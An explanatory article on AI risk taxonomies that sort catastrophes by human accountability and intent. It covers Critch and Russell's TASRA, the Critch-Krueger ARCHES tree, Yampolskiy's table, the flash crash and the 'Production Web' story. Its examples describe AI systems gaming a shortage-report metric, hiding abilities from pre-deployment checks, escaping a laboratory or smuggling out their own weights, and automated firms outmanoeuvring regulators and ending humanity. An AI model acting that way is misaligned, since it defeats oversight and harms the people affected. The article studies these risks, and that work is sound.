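# AI risk taxonomies based on accountability and intent

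## Sorting AI catastrophes by who is responsible or by what the AI does

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the ways in which artificial intelligence could do harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 74 such taxonomies, nearly all from after 2020, into one database. Research on the largest harms has mostly started from the AI system, and in particular from the possibility that one powerful system pursues something its developers never wanted. A smaller number of taxonomies start from people. They sort catastrophes by who brought them about, whether those people acted together, and what they expected or wanted to happen. The best known is *TASRA* (2023), short for "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". In it, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguish six types of risk, from harm for which no one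 is primarily accountable to states deliberately using AI as a weapon.

The two approaches can classify the same disaster differently. Suppose a company sells an AI system that orders medicines for most of a country's hospitals. The developers trained it to spend less on stock without letting shelves run empty, and they measured empty shelves by the shortage reports that hospital staff filed. The system learns that staff file fewer reports when the form is longer and more tedious, so it lengthens the form and keeps ordering less. Although nobody at the company wanted this, several cities run out of insulin and antibiotics by winter, and thousands of patients die.

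Someone sorting by the system's behaviour would note that it was pursuing fewer reports rather than the full shelves its developers wanted. That mismatch is *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing goals, or behaving in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. The obvious repairs are technical, such as a better measure of shortages or a separate monitor that checks the orders.

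Someone sorting by human responsibility needs to know what the company knew, which the story has not yet said. Perhaps the engineers tested the system for a year and saw nothing wrong. Or perhaps an engineer showed the managers in spring that reports were falling while pharmacists were counting less stock on the shelves, and the managers went ahead because a large contract was up for renewal. The system does the same thing in both versions, and the same patients die. But in the second version, the managers already had the information that better testing would have given them, and they had a reason to ignore it.

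The case can also be varied the other way, with the same managers brushing aside a warning of shortages but a machine that leaves the form alone and simply misjudges how bad the flu season will be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "misalignment" more narrowly than the definition above, requiring that the system *knowingly* cause harm against the developer's intent. It classes harm the system did not realise it was causing as a mistake. By these definitions the case has moved from misalignment to mistakes, a separate area of risk, though nothing about the managers has changed.

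An *agent-centric taxonomy* sorts AI harms by the goals and behaviour of the AI system. An *accountability-based taxonomy* sorts them by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and what they expected or intended. Critch and Russell wanted a taxonomy based on accountability partly because serious harm can also come from many systems interacting, or from people misusing a system that does what its user asks.

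Few published schemes sort purely by who is responsible or purely by what the AI does. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say they sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, but they allow the AI system itself to be the responsible party. They list corporate indifference among the "amplifiers" that make every kind of risk worse, so the hospital deaths would count as misalignment whether or not anyone had warned the managers. Critch and Russell instead give that indifference its own category.

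### Causing a harm, being responsible for it, answering for it

Many people and things caused the hospital deaths, in the sense that the outcome would have been better without their contribution. The system placed the orders, engineers chose to measure its performance by shortage reports, and a ministry let one supplier serve nearly every hospital. Tired nurses also gave up on a long form, though hardly anyone would hold them responsible.

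Philosophers usually require more than a causal link before they hold a person morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes three conditions shared by most accounts: the person's action contributed to the outcome, the person could consider its possible consequences, and the person was free to choose. The nurses don't meet the second condition, while the warned managers meet all three. Blame for real technical disasters tends to be harder to assign. The encyclopedia's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame a single person.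 Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It doesn't show that nobody was responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) adopts the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, that can ask questions and pass judgment, with consequences for the actor. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the duty to give reasons from being an appropriate target of resentment, and allows blame only when the person in charge can neither justify nor excuse what she did.

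A minister may have to answer for a shortage she could not have known about, while managers who suppressed a warning may answer to nobody if no court or regulator has the power to question them. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on the accounts of AI practitioners, uses the term "accountability displacement" for cases where accountability shifts away from the people who are really responsible. Users make this worse when they hold a human-sounding AI system accountable, although it cannot understand or experience the consequences.

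Critch and Russell use "accountable" more loosely than Bovens does. They first ask whether a unified group is "identifiable as primarily accountable for creating the AI technology", which is close to asking who made it. That question can have a clear answer even in a country with no forum to demand an account.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a short story in which a user and an AI system together cause bank accounts to be hacked. Participants rated each party on scales from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked for money and the system chose hacking by itself, participants gave the system an average rating of 80 for causal responsibility and the user 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the averages were 62 for the system and 82 for the user. Adding the developer to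 the story lowered the user's causal rating but not the system's.

These are laypeople's judgments of one fictional crime, with roughly fifty people per version in the first two experiments. They are weak evidence of how an inquiry would treat a national disaster. Still, they suggest that in a typical misalignment story people will look first at the AI system, and Bovens's definition covers persons, groups and organisations but not AI systems.

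"Responsible" also has a forward-looking sense that is easy to confuse with these. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who was most responsible for *addressing* each of 24 AI risks, meaning a combination of who can act, who ought to, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. The experts ranked developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies highest, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. A regulator can rank high for a harm that some company would cause. An accountability-based taxonomy instead traces a harm, usually an imagined one, back to the people whose actions led to it.

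### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

Several of Critch and Russell's questions are about whether the *creators*, their word for the people or institutions that build the technology, expected harm and whether they wanted it.

The distinction between wanting and expecting a harm has long been part of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a terror bomber who intends to kill civilians to break the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber, by contrast, aims at a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, but does not intend their deaths. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example of harm that the agent does not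 foresee. John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm.

Foreseeing a harm without intending it is no excuse by itself. The tactical bomber can still be morally responsible for the dead civilians, and defenders of double effect require him to have a proportionate reason and to keep the harm as small as he can. The warned hospital managers are in his position, with a contract renewal in place of the military target. (Courts grade these states of mind more finely.)

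Some failures to foresee harm are also more blameworthy than others. John may have had no way of knowing, or he may have walked past a sign that read "Caution: activates treadmill". Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance, as in the second case, does not fully excuse a person, and they commonly ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen. Critch and Russell instead ask what the creators *expect*. A company that avoids the one test that would have alarmed it expects no harm, so anyone who applies their question literally will group it with a company that tested carefully and was unlucky.

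Other schemes divide the cases differently. In the database that Slattery and colleagues maintain, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, the two bombers belong together and only John is separate, and the warned managers caused the deaths intentionally.

Disapproval can also distort judgments of intent. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If that holds for people who classify AI disasters, those who already think badly of a company will tend to mistake the side effects of its actions for its goals. A company memo written before the harm is better evidence of intent than the classifier's disapproval.

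### Decision trees and the test of usefulness

Critch and Russell arrange their questions as a decision tree. It starts with any harm on the scale of a whole society, and each answer to a yes-or-no question leads either to a category or to another question. In both versions of the hospital case, one company made the system and expected it to have a large effect. The next question is whether the company expected a substantial risk to society. The unwarned company did not, which settles its category, but the warned company did, so its case goes on to the question of whether it wanted the harm and is categorized by the answer "no".

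The taxonomy is modeled on the fault tree, which safety engineers use to make sure that they have covered every way a system can fail. A tree guarantees that the categories are *exhaustive*, meaning that every possible case falls into at least one, as long as the answers at each fork cover all the possibilities, as "yes" and "no" do. A tree of yes-or-no questions also makes the categories *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no case falls into more than one, provided that each question has a single answer for each case. For example, "Did the company expect the risk?" is hard to answer with a single yes or no if one engineer expected it and the board did not.

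Taxonomies that are not structured as a tree often give up either mutually exclusive categories or full coverage. Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies aim for full coverage but let a risk fit several categories, while others stay short and leave cases out. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) belongs under both misuse and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly fits two of their 24 risks. A taxonomy can easily achieve full coverage by adding an "Other" category. Slattery and colleagues use one for risks that they could not attribute to humans or AI alone, and it holds 21 percent of the risks they coded.

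Critch (2023) announced the paper in a forum post of the same name. He hoped it would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks, a method he thought people outside his online community often did not value. He and Russell also acknowledged that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but useless. For example, they wrote, sorting all AI harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number produces an exhaustive taxonomy with two categories and no analytical value. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

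This gives two tests for any category: whether people would have missed the risk without it, and whether it points to a different remedy from a neighbouring category. The prime-number scheme fails both. The distinction between the warned and the unwarned company passes the second, because more testing before release might have saved the unwarned company's patients, whereas the warned company needed somebody outside it with the power to stop the launch. The distinction between misalignment and mistakes also passes the second test if Shah and colleagues are right that ordinary safety engineering can handle a system that errs, while a system working against its developer needs the kind of defences used against a hostile insider.

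Other papers use different standards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) follows Nickerson and colleagues, who say a useful taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. A taxonomy could meet all five criteria without changing what anyone does. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) comes closer to meeting Critch and Russell's demand. It presents 15 categories of risk from AI agents at work and compares each with ten established classifications to find what the older lists had overlooked. If a category is missing from all ten, that is decent evidence that people had overlooked something, though it doesn't show whether the category needs a new remedy.

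The choice of remedies also depends on who is choosing. Shah and colleagues, writing as developers, set aside structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and that no single change of behaviour would have prevented. A legislature might well start with these risks.

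## 2015 to 2020: from the maker's intent to the developers' knowledge

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believed he was the first to systematically classify how an AI system could become dangerous. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) centres on a table that sorts these pathways by cause and by stage, either before or after deployment. Three of the causes are external: someone makes the system dangerous on purpose, someone does so by mistake, or the danger comes from the system's environment. The fourth is internal, and Yampolskiy labels it "independently", meaning that the system modified itself.

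An AI can be made dangerous on purpose before deployment, as when a military builds a killer robot, or after deployment, as when a hacker reverses the objective of a medical system so that it maximizes cancer cases. Mistakes include bugs, badly chosen goals and careless commands. Environmental causes include a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware. An AI becomes dangerous independently when it grows from a simple "seed" by improving itself and ends up pursuing its own goals.

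Most safety research at the time dealt with poor design, but Yampolskiy thought deliberate malevolence was the more important problem. Someone who wants a dangerous AI can build in every other kind of flaw, which makes such a system the hardest to defend against. He also thought that sceptics, who can argue that a harmful side effect may never appear in the finished system, could not make the same argument about an AI designed as a weapon.

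This table has no separate column for misalignment. Yampolskiy lists goals that conflict with human values under mistakes, but he puts a self-improving system that abandons its built-in rules under independent causes, even though both problems start with a designer. He acknowledges that most of the problems could fit several categories and says he put each where it was most likely to occur.

Critch and Russell later objected that the table is not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. If several AI systems with different objectives cause a disaster together, there may be no "creator's intent" to classify. Yampolskiy had noticed that a group of AIs can be dangerous even when each member is safe. But he classified this under independent causes, so the table treats it only as something the machines did and omits the people who released them without consulting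 each other.

The table remained influential anyway. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) reduced it to whether a risk arises on purpose or by mistake, and before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues chose the table as the starting point for sorting their database because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, still sorts by timing, responsible entity and intent. But when a system fails because it was poorly adapted to local conditions, the framework lists the AI system as the responsible entity and leaves out whoever adapted it.

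### AI that humanity can neither stop nor survive

Critch was working on the problem of divided creators before he and Russell raised it as an objection to Yampolskiy. He and David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which is about how AI research could make human extinction less likely. Its taxonomy depends on two definitions.

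An AI system or technology is *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if everyone alive, acting together, could not then stop or reverse the change. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch described a robot that meets only the first condition. It goes door to door selling solar panels so cheaply that countries give up fossil fuels. This would transform world politics, but people could stop the robot by not answering the door.

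Prepotence doesn't require superintelligence. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by replicating faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think an AI system could overwhelm civilization in a similar way. CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Critch worked, described prepotence as likely to arrive before superintelligence in its 2020 announcement of the work.

*Misaligned prepotent AI* is AI whose deployment would bring about conditions that humanity cannot survive. "Misaligned" usually describes a system whose goals don't match someone's intentions, but here it depends on the outcome. An AI that does exactly what its owner ordered is misaligned if the order leads to extinction, while the term doesn't cover an AI that seizes the planet against its developers' wishes but keeps humans alive in misery. When the interviewer remarked that some futures are worse than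 extinction, Critch answered that this was why he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word. He and Krueger had used "misaligned" because some early readers preferred it.

Critch and Krueger expect most prepotent AI to be misaligned in this sense unless people make a great effort to prevent it. Humans need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on Mars, so most large changes that nobody can stop would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for us. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, doubted this in the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that a generally intelligent AI could easily keep humans alive if it tried to, just as humans could easily preserve the habitats of deer. He found extinction more plausible when many AI systems each serve different users who are in conflict, because the combined result is then closer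 to random.

### Four questions about the developers

The Critch and Krueger decision tree starts with the deployment of misaligned prepotent AI, including cases where a technology already in use becomes such an AI. It sorts these cases into five categories using four yes-or-no questions, and the first "yes" determines the category.

| Question | Category if the answer is yes | What would help to avoid it |
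|---|---|---|
| Was there no single team primarily responsible for developing the technology? | Uncoordinated development | Trusted assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could become in combination |
| Did the team fail to recognize that the technology was, or would become, prepotent? | Unrecognized prepotence | A rigorous theory for recognizing prepotence |
| Did the team fail to recognize that it was, or would become, misaligned? | Unrecognized misalignment | A rigorous discipline for aligning powerful systems and detecting misalignment |
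| Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? | Involuntary deployment | Ways for well-meaning developers to prevent harmful use of their inventions |
| (The answer to all four is no) | Voluntary deployment | Ways to keep misguided people from building or releasing the technology |

In an imaginary example of uncoordinated development, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage machine-learning development online. The system lacks a key cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. Meanwhile, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody has tried to make the combination safe. Some people in both groups may have seen the danger, but each group had its own incentives to carry on, much as countries have their own incentives to keep emitting carbon.

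Critch and Krueger write that one could argue neither group was *solely* responsible. But the question in their tree is whether any team was *primarily* responsible, and Group A built and deployed the system that took over. If Group A was primarily responsible, the case moves to the second question and fits unrecognized prepotence, which includes systems that become prepotent after release and surprise their developers. However, the tree doesn't help weigh Group A's contribution against Group B's.

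They also suggest using the category "uncoordinated development" when developers are too poorly coordinated to have a clear consensus about the danger. This could cover a company whose engineers expect a disaster but whose board does not. But that classification would be convenient for the board, because the company's failure to listen to its engineers would become a reason to say that no single team was responsible.

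Unrecognized prepotence includes cases where developers assess their system incorrectly or never assess it. The system may also hide its abilities. This could happen because the developers' selection process happened to favour systems that concealed dangerous abilities, or because the system learned to get around the checks it had to pass before deployment. Critch and Krueger say their classification doesn't require attributing an intention to the system, although such learned evasion could be called intentional deception.

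In unrecognized misalignment, the developers know or suspect that they have built something unstoppable, but they intend to do good with it and overestimate how well they have aligned it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described this as trying to take over the world and accidentally destroying it.

Involuntary deployment happens to developers who understand the system they have built. They might accidentally release a dangerous system they are studying in a laboratory, or hackers or soldiers might steal it. A running copy might also develop the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it. The familiar story of an AI escaping from its makers is thus listed as a security failure, alongside theft. An AI already in use could also become dangerous without changing, if a war left humanity too weak to withstand its effects.

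Developers might deploy such a technology voluntarily out of indifference, malice or confusion. The indifferent don't care about the survival of the species and pursue something else that will end it as a side effect. The confused have accepted a bad moral argument, possibly one that an AI system produced. The example of malice is a military or terrorist organisation that hopes to control the technology and threaten its enemies with it, so even the malicious developers need not want everyone to die. All of these people share a category because they gave permission. (Critch and Russell later gave indifference its own type, split deliberate harm between criminals and states, and put diffusion of responsibility in place of uncoordinated development.)

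### Misalignment at the root of the tree

Because Critch and Krueger define misalignment by its outcome and put it at the root of their tree, all five categories consist of misaligned AI. The categories differ in what the developers knew and what they permitted. Shah summarised them in the Alignment Newsletter as depending on the "beliefs, actions and goals of the developers". Someone sorting by the AI's behaviour would normally put a terrorist's doomsday machine under misuse, and a system that escapes a laboratory by scheming under misalignment. The tree classes both as misaligned and separates them by whether the developers permitted the outcome.

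Better alignment methods are the obvious remedy for only one of the five categories, unrecognized misalignment. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said he thought this category led people to concentrate on aligning a single AI with a single person. They imagine building a powerful AI to fix the world, so they need it to do what they want.

The tree probably makes alignment research look less useful than it is, though. A system that reliably did what its developers wanted would not try to get out of the laboratory, and might do less damage if it turned out to be more powerful than they expected. Each category identifies one thing that went wrong, but several other precautions would often have prevented the disaster too.

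The questions about recognition are also hard to answer when developers are unsure. Suppose a team releases a system that it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. If recognizing misalignment means believing that the disaster will happen, the team failed to recognize it and belongs with teams that had no idea. If suspicion is enough, as in some of Critch and Krueger's examples, the team deployed the system voluntarily and belongs with the indifferent. Critch and Russell's later question, whether the creators expected a substantial *risk*, suits this case better.

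Krueger came to expect recklessness of this kind. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk), Krueger (2023) objected to dividing possible catastrophes into accidents and deliberate misuse. He argued in the comments that a known side effect is not an accident. In the post, he wrote that most of the risk was "structural", like climate change, and that he expected "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment".

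Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point. He worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, opposed naming the risk after the developers' state of mind, as the suggested name "recklessness" did. He thought developers would examine their own thoughts, find none that felt negligent, and conclude that the risk was low. He also thought that arguing about people's psychology would distract from the properties of the AI. This is a serious objection to using the ARCHES tree as a checklist for developers, since a team can't report a danger it hasn't recognized. The objection matters less for an outside investigator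 who can read what the developers wrote to each other.

### When the developer is a machine, or many people

"The developers" are harder to identify once AI systems build other AI systems. In a footnote, Critch and Krueger suppose that System A builds System B, and that System B brings about conditions humanity cannot survive. They leave open whether System A also brought about those conditions, but point out that nobody can make a scientific claim that a system *won't* bring about extinction without settling on a definition of "bring about".

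The answer also affects the classification. If System A brought about the disaster, it was itself misaligned prepotent AI, and an investigator can ask what its human developers knew. If only System B did, the immediate developer was a machine. The questions about what the team recognized and permitted don't clearly apply to any person in that case, unless the investigator also counts System A's makers as System B's developers.

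Critch and Krueger prefer to keep people in view. They describe the use of AI as delegation, in which humans hand tasks to machines, and they treat humans as "the primary seat of agency". They distinguish four kinds of delegation by the number of humans and AI systems involved, always giving the humans first:

- single/single: one human delegates to one AI system
- single/multi: one human delegates to several AI systems
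- multi/single: several humans delegate to one AI system
- multi/multi: several humans delegate to several AI systems

A company can count as a single human if it is united enough, but how united it must be is left open. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he began using these terms in a 2018 course at Berkeley because his students kept confusing the scenarios.

Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that single/single delegation to a powerful system won't remain single/single for long. Outsiders will want a share of the control, the creators may disagree about how to use the system, and selling copies or imitating it can be profitable. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined that OpenAI might summarize customers' emails for Microsoft, whose developers would then use the summaries to decide what to fix. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI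 for the summaries and Microsoft for the product, but nobody is responsible for the whole.

Critch said in the same interview that most of the likeliest risks were cases of uncoordinated development, though he found these hard to define and didn't know how to solve them. He expected industry to solve most of single/single alignment because a company can't sell a powerful product that doesn't do what the customer wants. Solving it would then move powerful AI from the laboratory into the economy, leaving less time to prepare for interactions among many systems. This guess about commercial incentives would be wrong if a product could satisfy its buyers for years despite a serious hidden flaw.

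Critch and Krueger are more cautious about whether people will manage to coordinate. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful example, since it banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They also cite two failures of coordination, the First World War and the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" caused by competing firms' trading algorithms. They make no prediction and argue for preparing in either case.

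### Social conditions behind the five categories

The tree shows what a team knew when its technology became a threat to the species, but not why the team was ignorant, hurried or desperate. Critch and Krueger address this with a second tier of risks, which are social conditions that make the events in the tree more likely. They discuss four, without claiming that the list is exhaustive: an unsafe race between developers, AI displacing humans from the economy, people becoming physically or mentally weaker as machines do more for them, and a loss of the ability to discuss extinction risks sensibly.

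In a development race, two teams compete in the hope that the more successful one will gain wealth or power. Both may understand how hard it is to align their systems and still move resources from safety to capabilities to avoid losing. They are then less likely to coordinate or to notice that a system is prepotent or misaligned. Security is also harder to set up in a hurry, so accidental release and theft become more likely. A team that belongs to a military or terrorist organisation might deploy its technology deliberately in a desperate attempt to overthrow its rivals.

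A race therefore makes all five categories more likely, and Critch and Krueger look to the competitors' incentives for a remedy. Giving the developers better information might not be enough. A team could recognize that its system was dangerous and still release it because it believed a less careful rival was a month behind. In the tree, this would be voluntary deployment, the same category as a release by terrorists, and only the second tier would explain why a team that wanted humanity to survive had released the system.

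## 2021: the Production Web and harm for which no one is responsible

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Critch and Krueger cited this "flash crash" as a failure of coordination. Critch and Russell later used it to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, the first of their six types, in which no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology that does the harm. They wrote that interactions between trading algorithms from a variety of companies had taken more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell thought this might not always be possible once AI is more powerful and widespread.

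Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September. They reported that a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the company's algorithm sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The futures exchange's systems then paused trading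 for five seconds, and the price of the contracts began to recover.

The mutual fund company may have been careless to use an algorithm that ignored the price, but the sale was legal. The high-frequency traders' algorithms did roughly what their owners wanted. Nobody had designed the interaction between these programs, and no single firm could have tested it in advance.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him, but US prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. On the day of the crash, his software had placed large sell orders and kept moving them away from the market price so that nobody would accept them. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in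 2016, and in 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

Sarao was plainly responsible for his own fraud, but it's much less clear that he was primarily responsible for the crash. The authorities said he contributed to it. He had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash, and on 6 May he switched the program off a few minutes before the market reached its lowest point. Critch and Russell also ask who *created* the technology, and Sarao didn't help create the other traders' algorithms. The flash crash can therefore stay in their category. Still, the public didn't learn for almost five years that someone had been deliberately deceiving the market that afternoon. When investigators conclude soon after a disaster that nobody was at fault, they may not have found the people who were.

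### Measuring one person's part in a shared result

The difficulty of blaming any one person for the Therac-25 overdoses is an example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in a 1980 article about public officials. He thought people should judge officials as individuals, by what each one contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person did or knew, and also blaming the whole group, since this tends to excuse each member. A market is a harder case than a government in one respect, because there is nobody at the top to blame.

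In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put a number on each person's part. Suppose that a result doesn't depend on what you did, because enough other people did the same. Count the fewest changes to other people's actions that would make yours decisive, and call this number k. Your *degree of responsibility* is then

1/(k + 1).

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching sides, with no other changes needed. So k is 0, and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch first, making the vote 6 to 5, before one voter's switch could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

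These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 100 percent. Each of the six voters in the close election is fully responsible, while everyone is less responsible in a landslide. Suppose that a hundred companies hand over all their decisions to AI, and that humans would have kept control of the economy if at least 41 had refused. Forty others would have to refuse before one company's refusal made the difference, so each company's degree of responsibility is 1/41, or about 2 percent. If fewer companies had handed over their decisions and humans had still lost control, each of those companies would have been more responsible.

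The measure leaves out what people knew and what they wanted. A voter who believed the candidate's lies gets the same number as one who helped to write them. It also leaves out how hard the changes would be to make. Forty companies might find it very hard to refuse if their rivals would then take their customers.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate *degree of blame*, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. In their example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The person who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame still does not depend on intent, since someone who hopes to kill the prisoner gets the same 1/10 as someone who hopes for a blank.

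### The companies that stop needing people

In March 2021, Critch published a forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, containing his best-known story about harm with many causes. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors instead of one. Critch wanted to show how AI could lead to human extinction without any single human or machine being the cause.

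The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyse a business's cash flow, workflows and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly and even settle some conflicts between employees. Businesses that don't automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

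The most automated companies can negotiate faster and more creatively, and they begin to trade with one another. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs. One of them develops an "engineer-assistant" that can improve the management software. Within a few years, all the workers at most of these companies have left with generous retirement packages, and machines have replaced them.

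Each company is now, loosely speaking, "maximizing production" in its industry. Its real objectives are in a large network of parameters that nobody can interpret, which developers tuned for productive business practices early in the boom. Goods and services become very cheap. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail that would have helped them understand what is going on. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

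People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to live.

Most of what people do in this story is ordinary. Researchers publish their work, managers buy useful software, and employees accept good offers to retire early. Critch says the courts can't help because US antitrust law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, who in this story are receiving large amounts of cheap goods. Some of the people involved may still be responsible for what happens, but no court can hold them accountable.

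### Outcomes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch wrote several versions of the story. In one, the companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments can't do this without a civil war. All these versions end in human extinction.

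Critch calls what they have in common a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

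In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop, comparable to a thermostat in that it corrects deviations. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so the economy as a whole continues towards automation. He gives two ways of explaining the resulting extinction, which he considers compatible:

- Many agents together destroyed humanity. Each played a significant part, but none was primarily the cause.
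- Competitive pressure to increase production gradually excluded humans from controlling the world and then from existing.

Someone who accepts the first explanation would try to make sure that every agent cares enough about human survival, while someone who accepts the second would try to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a competitive market in which private regulators try to find better solutions to AI risks.

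Critch's "flash war" story applies the idea to the popular proposal of keeping a human in the loop. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects one. In one version, a detection system malfunctions and retaliation follows automatically. In the other, the same malfunction misleads a team of human officers, who have public instructions to retaliate and do so. It's easier to find someone to blame in the second version, because people gave the order, but everyone dies in both. Critch says one could also call this war an accident and try to prevent it with more reliable detectors. He thinks deterring threats with threats is an essential part of the cause as well.

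If the process is robust, any company can say that its own restraint would have changed nothing. This may be true and still be a poor excuse, since all its rivals can say the same. The limits of individual restraint suggest that legislators and regulators are best placed to prevent the disaster, because they can change the conditions for every company at once. They would be responsible in the forward-looking sense used in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, even though they built none of the technology.

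However, the stories don't show that the process is robust. Critch wrote all the versions, so their identical endings are his choice. He argues only that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. A commenter who admired the post noted that nearly all the scenarios assume businesses quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

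A faster version of the story has a more obvious culprit. A company called CoinMart invents a digital currency and, to raise its value, releases free bargaining software. Other people use the software to create automated organisations that trade in the currency. Within months these organisations are running news sites that influence public opinion, and by the second year three of them are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. The extinction unfolds in much the same way as in the slower version. But although many people deployed the software, an investigator could reasonably decide that CoinMart was primarily accountable, because it created both the software and the reason to use it.

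### Would an aligned chief executive let this happen?

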